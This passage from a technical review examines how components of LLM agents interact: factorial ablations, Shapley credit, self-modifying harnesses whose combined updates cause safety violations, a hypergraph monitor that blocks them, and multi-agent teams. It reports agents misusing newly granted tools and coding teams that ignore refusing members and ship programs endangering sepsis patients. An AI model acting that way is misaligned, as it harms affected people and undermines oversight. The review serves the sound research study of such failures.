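| None | 0.047 | 0.284 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | 0.212 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.099 | 0.217 |
| Reflection and structured reasoning | 0.054 | 0.271 |

The interaction effect of tool use and reflection is 0.212 − 0.284 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.075. Reflection barely changes the score of an agent without tool use, but it lowers the score of an agent with tool use by 0.072.

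The interaction between reflection and structured reasoning depends on tool use. With tool use on, the interaction effect is 0.271 − 0.212 − 0.217 + 0.284 = +0.126. With tool use off, it is 0.054 − 0.050 − 0.099 + 0.047 = −0.048. The three-way effect is the difference, about +0.174 from these rounded scores and +0.175 in Liu's calculation. Reflection or structured reasoning alone lowers the tool-using agent's score by about 0.07, so adding the two losses would give an expected score of about 0.145 with both. The actual score was 0.271. Rushby's argument about verified pairs applies here too, because nobody could have calculated this score from tests of single components and pairs.

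Liu rightly calls the three-way effect exploratory. Its 95% confidence interval runs from +0.004 to +0.352, and the effect was close to zero on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The HotpotQA figures also come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. When Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten seeds, tool use averaged 0.233 alone, 0.193 with reflection, 0.215 with structured reasoning, and 0.220 with both. The interaction effect of reflection and structured reasoning in a tool-using agent therefore fell from +0.126 to +0.045. Liu lists ten-seed averages only for combinations that include tool use, so they can't be used to recalculate the −0.075 or the +0.175.

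Another comparison changed direction between the single run and the ten-seed averages. Adding reflection to an agent with planning, tool use and structured reasoning raised its score from 0.147 to 0.254 in the single run, but lowered it from 0.181 to 0.170 in the averages. One run on 100 questions is too little evidence for an interaction of this size.

### Harmful additions with no interaction

The most reliable result in Liu's experiment is that the agent with all five components did worse than the agent with tool use alone. Over ten seeds, the full agent averaged 0.177 and the tool-use agent averaged 0.233. The tool-use agent scored higher in eight of the ten runs. Liu calls this "cross-component interference" and defines it as any case in which adding a component to a set lowers the score.

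This definition doesn't require an interaction. Suppose planning wasted a few steps and lowered every agent's score by 0.03, whatever else the agent contained. Liu would count interference in every combination, but all of planning's interaction effects would be zero. A developer would need to remove planning rather than investigate a combination. Conversely, the three-way effect in the table is positive, even though tool use with both additions (0.271) scored slightly less than tool use alone (0.284).

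Liu's analysis suggests that most of the pattern involves no interaction. An additive model, which sums a fixed value for each component present, accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding a term for each pair of components raises this to 93.7% but makes predictions worse. When Liu predicted each combination's score from the other 31, the additive model accounted for 87.2% of the variation and the pairwise model for 74.8%. Liu concludes that the interference is mainly additive and that developers can assess the components independently.

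That advice probably goes too far. Turning tool use on or off explains about 86% of the variation by itself, so the simple model would look good even if the other four components interacted strongly. The separate effects of those four account for only about two fifths of the remaining variation, and the rest is interaction or noise. With 32 noisy scores, it is hard to tell which. The experiment shows that interactions aren't needed to explain the broad ranking, but it is weak evidence that they are absent.

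The comparison also unfairly favoured tool use, because its instructions included the command for submitting a final answer. Agents without tool use had no standard way to submit one. Their average score was 0.043, which left little room for any other component to lower it. Reflection could hardly have lowered the bare agent's score by 0.072, since that score was only 0.047. Some of the −0.075 may therefore be due to this floor.

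*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a factorial experiment on three mechanisms that might contaminate an agent's output. Contamination was 0% in all four combinations that lacked one particular mechanism, so those runs gave no information about how the other two interact. The paper leaves that question open and withdraws an interaction statistic reported in earlier versions.

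### Larger models and working tools

Liu found that the disadvantage of using the full set of components was smaller in stronger models. The best combination scored 32% higher than the full set with the 8B-parameter Llama model and 19% higher with the 70B version. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and the full set 0.398. The 70B and Haiku results each come from a single seed, and the 70B difference was not statistically significant.

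The penalty was smaller with the 70B model, but the interaction between tool use and reflection was larger. The agent scored 0.101 with no components, 0.079 with reflection, 0.369 with tool use and 0.441 with both. The interaction effect is therefore +0.094, whereas in the small model it was −0.075. The three-way effect with structured reasoning also changed sign, from about +0.174 to −0.054. The scores varied enough between seeds that some of this may be chance. But if the changes are real, a developer who replaces the language model can't assume that the other components will keep working together as they did.

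Two other studies from 2026 found sizeable interactions in stronger models. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested working tools, whereas Liu's components were all instructions. GPT-5.2 had to translate 400 theorem statements into Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. It could use a compiler that reports errors, a search tool for looking up definitions, and a specialised model that drafts translations. The researchers kept the general instructions the same and changed only the description of the available tools.

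Without the drafting model, the agent translated 19.75% of the statements faithfully with no tools, 33% with search, 61.25% with the compiler and 62% with both. The interaction effect between search and the compiler is therefore 62 − 61.25 − 33 + 19.75 = −12.5 percentage points. Averaged over the versions with and without the drafting model, it is −11.1 points.

The compiler's error messages reveal many of the missing or misspelt names that a search would find, so a developer who already has one of these tools gains little from the other. This overlap can explain the negative effect without any conflict between the two. Search still saved some work, since the agent called the compiler about 30% less often. The drafting model is more likely to conflict with the compiler. It raised the score by 3.9 points when the agent had no compiler and lowered it by 2.0 points when the agent had one, perhaps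 because the agent stuck too closely to a poor draft.

The "no tools" score came from a single attempt, while the other versions could take repeated steps. Some of the apparent benefit of adding a first tool may therefore come from having more than one try, which would make the overlap between search and the compiler look larger than it was.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, studied methods that improve an agent automatically by rewriting its prompts, skills or code. They took eight improved agents based on GPT-5.4, identified two groups of changes in each, A and B, and tested each group separately. If the finished agent is treated as A plus B, the interaction effects vary widely:

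| Agent's tasks | Neither | A | B | Finished agent | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, first agent | 27.4% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% | 0.0 |
| Banking, second agent | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% | −6.4 |
| Coding | 69.9% | 69.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% | +5.4 |

The second banking agent would have done better with A alone. In the coding agent, each group of changes was harmful on its own but the two together helped, so a developer who tested them separately would have rejected both. The other five effects ranged from −6.5 to +3.1. Each figure is an average over eight passes through the tasks, and success rates usually varied by 2 to 5 points between passes, so the smaller effects could easily be noise.

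Wang and colleagues tested only two groups of changes per agent, which takes four combinations. Testing every combination of ten components would take 1,024. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators* reports a design for four components that runs eight of the 16 combinations. Researchers can still separate the effect of each component from the effects of pairs, but they can't distinguish an interaction between two of the components from one between the other two.

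### Dividing the credit among components

Developers often want a single number for how much each component contributes. One option is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for sharing a reward among the members of a team. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the system's score when that component is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components one at a time.

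When only tool use and reflection are added to Liu's small model, tool use adds 0.237 if it comes first, and reflection then subtracts 0.072. If reflection comes first, it adds 0.003 and tool use then adds 0.162. The averages over both orders are about +0.200 for tool use and −0.035 for reflection, which sum to the total gain of 0.165. These averages do not show the interaction effect of −0.075 separately because each includes half of it.

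With all five components, Liu's Shapley values on HotpotQA are +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. A value near zero can mean that a component does nothing, or that it helps in some combinations and harms in others. In the same data, adding reflection to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.072, while adding it to tool use and structured reasoning together raised the score by 0.054. Shapley values also depend on the task, and the value for reflection on GSM8K was +0.065.

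*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values in a benchmark called CapaBench, which replaces components instead of removing them. Its agent has separate components for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all run by Llama 3 8B by default. The researchers tested all 16 ways of assigning either Llama or a substitute model to the four components. On algebra problems, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet only for planning lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%. Using it for planning, reasoning and action raised the rate to 78%.

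Yang and colleagues then built agents that used the model with the highest Shapley value for each component. In online shopping, the mixed agent succeeded on 43.3% of tasks, compared with 37.5% for the best agent that used one model for every component. But in mathematics the mixed agent scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% scored by an agent that used only Qwen2.5. The Shapley values came from agents that combined one test model with Llama, so they did not measure how two stronger models would work together.

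Removing a component also measures something different from replacing it. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in systems of several agents. If one agent assigns work to the others, removing it can stop the whole system, so a removal test concentrates the credit on that agent. Replacing its model with another keeps the role filled, and the credit spreads more evenly across the agents. A developer needs the removal test to decide whether to delete a component and the replacement test to choose a supplier.

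Removing components one at a time can also make duplicates look unimportant. In one system, two agents had the same role, and adding the second brought no further gain, so removing either one from the full team made little difference. Shapley values gave both agents credit because they also count smaller teams in which only one of the two is present. Still, removing one agent at a time usually gave a similar ranking with a fraction of the computation, so the full Shapley calculation isn't always worth doing.

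Some researchers have asked a language model to predict what would happen without a given agent, instead of running the reduced system. Lu and colleagues tested such predictions on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on Minecraft. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

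Whether a component seems important or harmful also depends on the test. Lu and colleagues examined a medical system in which several agents discuss a case. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy on medical questions but gave the largest improvement on a test of ethical reasoning.

### Causes, wording and rare failures

A factorial experiment can show that a combination of components caused a change in the average score, because the experimenter decides which components are on. Records of ordinary use are harder to interpret. For example, developers may add reflection mainly to agents that are already struggling, which would make it look harmful even if it helped.

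Knowing that a combination caused a change doesn't explain how it did so. Each of Liu's components added several hundred characters to the prompt, so the harm might have come from the extra length. To check, Liu replaced real components with meaningless text of equal length, and scores fell to about 0.03. But agents without tool use scored about the same, so the padded prompts seem to have lacked the tool instructions. Adding padding to an agent that kept its tool use would have been a better test.

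Logs can sometimes explain why adding a component makes a system worse. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that gets several attempts at a database question. After a failed attempt, it can receive a list of facts it has learned, a written reflection on the failure, or both. It solved 58.8% of the questions within five attempts with reflection alone, but 52.9% with both. The drop shows that adding the facts did harm, but not why. In one case, the facts already included the name of the right table, but the reflection began with an instruction to list all the tables. The agent followed that unnecessary instruction in four of five attempts. A developer could fix this conflict by checking the reflection's instructions against the known facts before giving them to the agent.

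When components consist of instructions, their wording can also affect the results. Liu rewrote the instructions in three equivalent versions. Tool use alone beat the full set by 3% to 20% in all three, but the ranking of the six combinations tested changed considerably between versions. In a preliminary test, changing only the order of the instructions for planning and tool use produced a 62% difference between the best and worst scores. An interaction effect measured with one set of prompts may therefore be partly due to the wording, and switching components on and off can't separate the effect of wording from the interaction between components.

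Averages can also hide large effects on individual tasks. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) reports that reflection changed a board-game agent's F1 score on single boards by as much as 0.14 in either direction, but the average change was −0.001. In Wang and colleagues' study, one banking agent's success rate rose by 5.2 points after it was modified. The modified agent solved 13 tasks that the original had never solved in eight passes, but failed every time on ten that the original had sometimes solved.

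Most of these experiments are short. Liu's agents had at most four steps per question, and "memory" meant an instruction to keep notes during those steps. Such a test can't show errors building up in a stored summary like ChatGPT's. To study this buildup, researchers would have to run the same long history with and without the memory, but the two conversations would soon diverge because the user would be answering different replies.

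Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose two of Liu's components caused a serious failure once in every 1,000 runs, but only when both were present. Any given pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, which gives 800 runs in the main experiment. The chance of never seeing the failure would be about 45%, and a single occurrence would barely change the average. A task score may not register violations that occur only after several changes are made together, so they need a test that looks for them directly.

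## Experiments on changes that are safe alone and unsafe together

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep rewriting their own harness, looking for safety violations that require two or more changes together. These agents store lessons from past tasks in memory, edit their prompts, write new skills and build new tools, and they keep these updates for later tasks. A developer can check each update before accepting it. A compositional safety failure occurs when updates that each pass this check produce a violation together.

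### Four versions of one agent

For each user request, the researchers took two updates to different components and ran the agent with neither update, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The request, the language model and the rest of the harness stayed the same.

A pair was eligible only if the original agent was safe and the agent with each update alone was safe and still did the user's task. The original agent did not have to complete the task. An eligible pair counted as a failure if the agent with both updates broke a safety rule and the record of its actions showed that this behaviour appeared only with both. If a violation scores 1 and a safe run scores 0, the interaction effect defined earlier is 1 for every failure.

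Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has a rule that members of an authorised group can use the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group in the agent's prompt, and the other adds an account, "BoA", to the list in its memory.

| Prompt | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Bob has no access, and BoA is not on the list |
| Bob added | Original | Bob has access, but not to BoA |
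| Original | BoA added | BoA is on the list, but Bob has no access |
| Bob added | BoA added | Bob can use BoA |

As with the calendar agent, the requirement here is unstated: this is a violation only if somebody wanted to keep Bob away from that account. In the experiments, the benchmarks supply such requirements by defining which actions are unsafe.

### Failures among pairs and triples

The researchers generated the updates with published methods for self-improving agents and included no attacks. Every agent used the language model Qwen3-32B. In the table, a "pair" means two updates tested on one request.

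| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible | Failures | Share of eligible pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

They also tested sets of three updates, which takes eight versions of the agent. A triple was eligible only if all seven versions with fewer than three updates passed. With all three updates applied, the agent failed for 15 of 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%). Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible triples, too few to be useful.

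Rushby had argued, and Spera had proved, that a triple can fail even when every pair in it is safe. These 18 triples are recorded examples in working agents, and a developer who tested every pair would have missed all of them.

### Why the rates differ

The failure rate among eligible pairs is about nine times higher on AgentDojo than on Agent Security Bench, mostly because of how the researchers built the tests. On AgentDojo they used 60 variants of a single request from a bank customer for a refund calculation. They tested only ten pairs of updates, each combining the same new tool with either a memory update or one of nine prompt updates. Each pair ran on all 60 variants, so the 22 failures could all come from one pair.

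Agent Security Bench covers ten agents with different jobs, such as finance, medicine and system administration. The researchers gave each agent a new tool that could do something consequential, such as shut down a system. They first tried each set of updates on the task that produced it. They discarded 61 of the 235 sets, some because the agent used the new tool when only one update was present. They also removed four tasks whose wording might have authorised the tool. They then ran the remaining updates on each agent's other tasks, many of which probably gave the agent no reason to use the tool.

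After this screening, 91% of the pairs on Agent Security Bench were eligible, compared with 26% on AgentDojo and 6% on Agent-SafetyBench. As a share of all the pairs tested, the failure rates are much closer, at 3.7%, 1.1% and 1.4%. The rate among eligible Agent-SafetyBench pairs is also very uncertain, since two failures in 11 pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common these failures are in deployed agents, and the figures would be a poor basis for doing so.

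In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 211,575 pairs of published skills in which each skill had passed a safety scan. Their scanner flagged 22% of the pairs because the two skills together gave an agent a risky set of abilities, such as reading private files and sending data over the internet. Human auditors upheld only about 18% of a sample of its warnings. The upheld combinations made harm possible, but the audit did not test whether an agent would do anything harmful with them.

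### Chance and the choice of model

Some of the recorded failures could be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating their runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent that used Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across its runs, even with the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, set to zero.

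Requiring three safe runs does not by itself rule out chance. If an agent breaks a safety rule at random in 1.5% of its runs, whatever updates it has, then among pairs whose first three runs were safe, the fourth run will still fail 1.5% of the time, which is the rate on Agent Security Bench. The 14% rate on AgentDojo is harder to explain by chance, because an agent that failed so often at random should also have failed often with one update. But 443 AgentDojo pairs were ineligible, and the researchers do not report how many of them were unsafe and how many were only unhelpful.

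Their inspection of each agent's actions gives some protection against this. If the violation consisted of using a new tool, the agent also could not have committed it before receiving that tool, so the tool was necessary, but the memory or prompt update may not have been. The ineligible pairs could help test whether chance was responsible. If it was, violations that occur with the tool alone but not with both updates should be about as common as violations that occur with both but not with the tool alone.

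The results might also differ with another language model. Wang and colleagues gave the same harmful request and the same pairs of skills to three Claude models. One complied fully in all nine trials, and another refused in all nine. In a separate control, six models from other companies complied in 11 of 18 trials with a suspicious pair of skills installed, but in 17 of 18 with no skills. Without the second figure, someone might have blamed the pair for the compliance in those 11 trials, so these experiments need a version with neither change.

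Whether an update is safe alone also depends on the requests the agent receives. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that expert-written skills raised agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks by 8.7 points, but also raised a measure of unsafe actions under harmful requests by 12.7 points. A developer who tested those skills only on ordinary requests would have missed the increase in unsafe actions.

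### Monitoring combinations while the agent works

Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. An agent with ten versions each of its memory, its prompts and skills, and its tools has 300 pairs and 1,000 triples across the three groups. Adding one version to any group creates 20 more pairs and 100 more triples.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep a record of the combinations that seem likely to matter. They use a hypergraph, which is like an ordinary network except that one link can join more than two points. Each point is a version of a component, such as the prompt after Bob's addition, and each link joins versions that might interact. It works in three steps:

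1. When an update arrives, a program searches the part of the hypergraph related to it and proposes new links.
2. A smaller language model discards the links that seem implausible.
3. While the agent works, a monitor tracks which versions are influencing the current decision. Once every version in a link is active, the monitor checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

The researchers compared this with checking every action.

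| Benchmark | Failures with no monitor | With the hypergraph | With every action checked | Added seconds per task, hypergraph | Added seconds per task, every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 2 (1.3%) | 1 (0.6%) | 32.5 | 103.9 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 | 0 | 28.1 | 139.5 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 1 (0.08%) | 0 | 19.8 | 80.5 |

The hypergraph monitor checked only 20% to 34% of actions and stopped nearly as many failures as the other monitor. However, both monitors judged actions by the benchmark's definition of a violation, which the researchers also used to count failures. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the hypergraph triggers a check at the right moment. For a deployed agent, someone would first have to write that definition. Agents with the hypergraph monitor completed the task for 55% to 63% of eligible pairs, but the comparison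 has no such figure for unmonitored agents, so it is unclear how much useful work the monitor prevented.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem among skills alone, where individually harmless skills can lower an agent's success rate when combined. It recommends checking skills before they enter the agent, because removing them later does not reliably undo the damage. For example, a self-improving agent may already have learned new skills from tasks it did while a bad skill was affecting its behaviour. The four-version design does not capture this because it combines finished updates rather than following one agent as it learns.

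### Teams of coding agents

The interacting components can also be whole agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. On average, teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones, even though every member used the same model as the single agent.

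The researchers traced part of this difference to how agents handled refusals. In simulated consulting firms, some agents refused to work on an unethical proposal. The others stopped e-mailing them and carried on, so the final proposal seldom contained a refusal. But when the researchers compared only the proposals that did what the client asked, 78% of the ethical gap remained.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of the rest. In the main experiments, either a single agent or a team had to write a program. The team's manager divided the job into eight parts, and eight coders, who could not message each other, each wrote one part. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

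One program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The other program had to recommend 50 news articles that were popular but contained almost no misinformation, which was also impossible with the articles available.

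The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored on safety than the single agent. For the first task, the safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommendations free of misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

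Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

### Evidence for diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was endangering patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in the teams, even though each team had nine agents that could have done them.

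Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the original gap. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 12 points to 10, a 16% reduction that was not statistically significant.

The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers assigned agents to teams but did not control whether an agent tested or fixed anything, and they acknowledge that the share is not causal. Adjusting for testing and noticing reduced the gap only from 24 points to 17, and most of the overall reduction came from adjusting for attempts to fix the program. An agent that tries to make its program catch more cases will usually succeed, so adjusting for those attempts comes close to restating the result. The model that read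 the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations.

The researchers got better evidence by changing the teams themselves. In one version, the manager put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to edit any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's average score by 26 points, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not work reliably, and neither did adding reviewers or a group chat. It seems to matter that one particular agent is responsible for safety.

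On the news task, a safety lead alone added only 1.5 points. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. This combination added 32 points on the sepsis task and 8.5 on the news task. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested or fixed the program. It probably helped by making the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

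This comparison is less controlled than the four-version design. Moving from one agent to nine changes at once the number of agents, their instructions and how much of the job each one sees. The safety lead isolates one of these differences, but nobody tested a coder alone on one-eighth of the job. "Safe alone" here therefore means the model was safer when it had the whole job.

### Agents that work for different people

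Everyone in the coding teams had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users but share a resource. They compared a single agent that serves all users, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

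In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose members could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different jobs to do. With a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. As in the coding teams, no agent seems to have taken charge until the experimenters assigned a leader.

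In a simulated clinic, agents had to book urgent appointments by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when their agents could not message each other directly (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%). In the harder scenarios, where patients revealed their symptoms over several calls, some agent eventually had all the relevant information for 80% of the patients the teams failed to book in time. Many of these agents booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit and to act on what it heard, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. At least part of the gap between the teams and the coordinator therefore came from how each agent handled its own patient.

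In the personal-assistant setting, the agents share a food order or a booking, and one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. This timing fault resembles those in Zave's telephone list, and the remedy was just as simple. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

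Without any change, 45.5% of the same cases also succeeded when rerun. The rule therefore helped, but by much less than the 73.1% suggests.

### How much of this is emergent

If diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis gap, there is little left for the word "emergent" to add. The manager gave each coder one part of the program, and nobody had the job of making sure that the whole was safe. In the working classification given earlier, this is an unstated requirement for the coders, combined with an interaction between their separate jobs. Appointing a safety lead supplies the missing job. The gap also fails the replacement condition for a residual pattern, at least provisionally, since it ranged from 59 points to 1 depending on the model. (The five models were not equally capable, so they are not ideal replacements.)

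Responsibility can diffuse only in a group, so the explanation uses a concept that doesn't apply to a single agent. By the definitions of Steels and of Kopetz and colleagues, the gap might still be emergent. But each step is visible in an individual agent's transcript. One coder finishes its part and never runs the complete program, and another notices the missed cases and leaves them for someone else. A developer can find and change these steps without deciding whether the group has a new kind of property.

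In the news task, by contrast, the same explanation accounts for little of the gap. The rest is unexplained but not necessarily emergent, because the researchers did not test every other possible cause, such as how the manager divided the job.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour can be emergent only if its parts together carry information about the outcome that none of them carries alone. They call this "synergy". Their definition does not depend on whether anyone has explained the behaviour.

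Bob's bank account meets this condition. If the four versions of the agent are equally likely, the probability that Bob can use BoA is one in four. Knowing that the prompt update is present raises it to one in two, and so does knowing that the memory update is present. Knowing that both are present makes it certain. Information theorists measure such knowledge in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Knowing whether one update is present provides about 0.31 bits on average, and knowing this for both provides 0.81, so at least 0.19 bits are available only from the combination.

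On this definition, a failure can still be emergent after its cause has been traced. But the definition doesn't separate emergence from ordinary feature interaction, since the conflict between call waiting and call forwarding also depends on having both features. Designers can also deliberately encourage synergy. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten agents who could not communicate each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. Riedl and Rosas report that the groups showed synergy, and that telling agents to think about what the others might do made them take complementary roles.

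*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports perhaps the best candidate for an emergent group effect. Nine agents chose between two services, A and B, and could complete all eight available jobs only if at least six chose A and at least two chose B. In some groups every agent received the same number in its input, and in others each received a different one. For two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both kinds of group, but the two kinds completed markedly different numbers of jobs.

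Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this difference. Agents with the same input tend to make the same choice, so too many of them use one service and too few use the other. Giving the agents different numbers reduced the loss.

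## Agents built with separate state, memory and language components

Some researchers connect a mood tracker, a memory and a language model, let the agent run, and report lifelike behaviour such as a lingering mood, regret or a personality. Under the working classification, each reported behaviour may come from a component's update rule, from the language model alone, or from the coupling between components. A behaviour that none of these explains is a candidate for a residual pattern.

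These agents are harder to analyse than the calendar agent because each turn's output becomes part of the next turn's input. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent's decisions determine what goes into memory and the memory shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can affect many steps. The language model keeps nothing between steps except what the harness puts back into its input, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). A developer who suspects a loop can therefore break it in the harness and see what changes.

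### A constructed example: the distress loop

This example uses an invented agent, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Its state tracker keeps a distress score, s. If nothing is added to it, the score falls by a fifth each turn, so the next score is s′ = 0.8s. The memory supplies old notes to the language model and selects gloomier notes when the score is higher, with a gloominess of 0.6s. The tracker reads the model's resulting text and adds half of the text's gloominess to the score.

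Each component passes its own test. The tracker's score falls from 1 to about 0.11 in ten turns, and the memory returns equally gloomy notes whenever it receives the same score. With the two connected, the rule becomes:

s′ = 0.8s + 0.5 × 0.6s = 1.1s

After ten turns the score is about 2.6 times its starting value. This is an unforeseen interaction, and two lines of algebra are enough to predict it. Someone reading the replies might call it emergent, because they would see the agent sink into despair although nothing bad had happened. If the memory's 0.6 were any number below 0.4, the total would be less than 1 and the distress would fade. Cutting either connection would also work. The interaction is plausible, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case study that deliberately gives a simulated person's negative memories more importance, to make recall more human-like.

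Real agents would be harder to predict. Most trackers cap the score. If the maximum is 10, a score that starts at 1 reaches it in 25 turns and stays there. A developer who first looked at the agent after that would see a constant, extreme mood and could mistake it for a fixed personality.

A short test can miss the loop if there is a delay. Suppose the memory selects notes according to the score five turns earlier, and there was no distress before the test. For the first five turns, the score falls exactly as it would without the memory, to about 0.33. It then climbs unevenly, but it is still only 0.72 after ten turns and doesn't exceed its starting value until turn 19, so the agent would probably pass a ten-turn test.

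The language generator is the hardest component to predict, because its replies need not be proportional to the notes it reads. Suppose it writes calm replies until the score passes 2 and fully gloomy ones after that. Below 2 the score shrinks by a fifth each turn, and above 2 it grows by a tenth. A bad moment that raises the score to 1.9 then fades, but after one that raises it to 2.1, the score keeps rising and the replies stay gloomy. To predict this, a developer would have to measure how the generator responds to gloomy text, which may vary with the topic, the model and chance. The developer could still use algebra to show that the loop could run away, but would need repeated runs to find out how often it does.

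### Evidence for loops in real systems

A distress loop may not need a tracker or a separate memory, because a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave language models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. The average for Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth.

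The repeated rejections could have caused this rise in frustration without any loop. An experimenter could test this by hiding the model's earlier replies from it while still rejecting every answer. If the frustration then stopped rising, the loop would be largely responsible.

The rise also depended on the generator. Over 70% of Gemma 27B's eight-turn conversations contained high distress, compared with fewer than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies reduced the share of Gemma's replies that were highly distressed from 35% to 0.3%. But when Soligo and colleagues started the retrained model in the middle of an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly distressed. Distressed text in the input can therefore prolong distress, as a loop would require. Like the agent with a threshold at 2,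 the retrained model rarely entered the bad state but often failed to leave it.

Feedback loops through stored memory can spread mistakes as well as moods. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that work out general rules from past attempts. A wrong rule can lead to a bad attempt, from which the agent may derive the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. The researchers compared agents that stored their rules with agents that discarded each rule after one task. On simulated household tasks, an agent using Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time if it discarded its rules and 26.7% if it kept them. The success rates with Qwen3-Coder-Next were much closer, at 96.0% and 92.7%.

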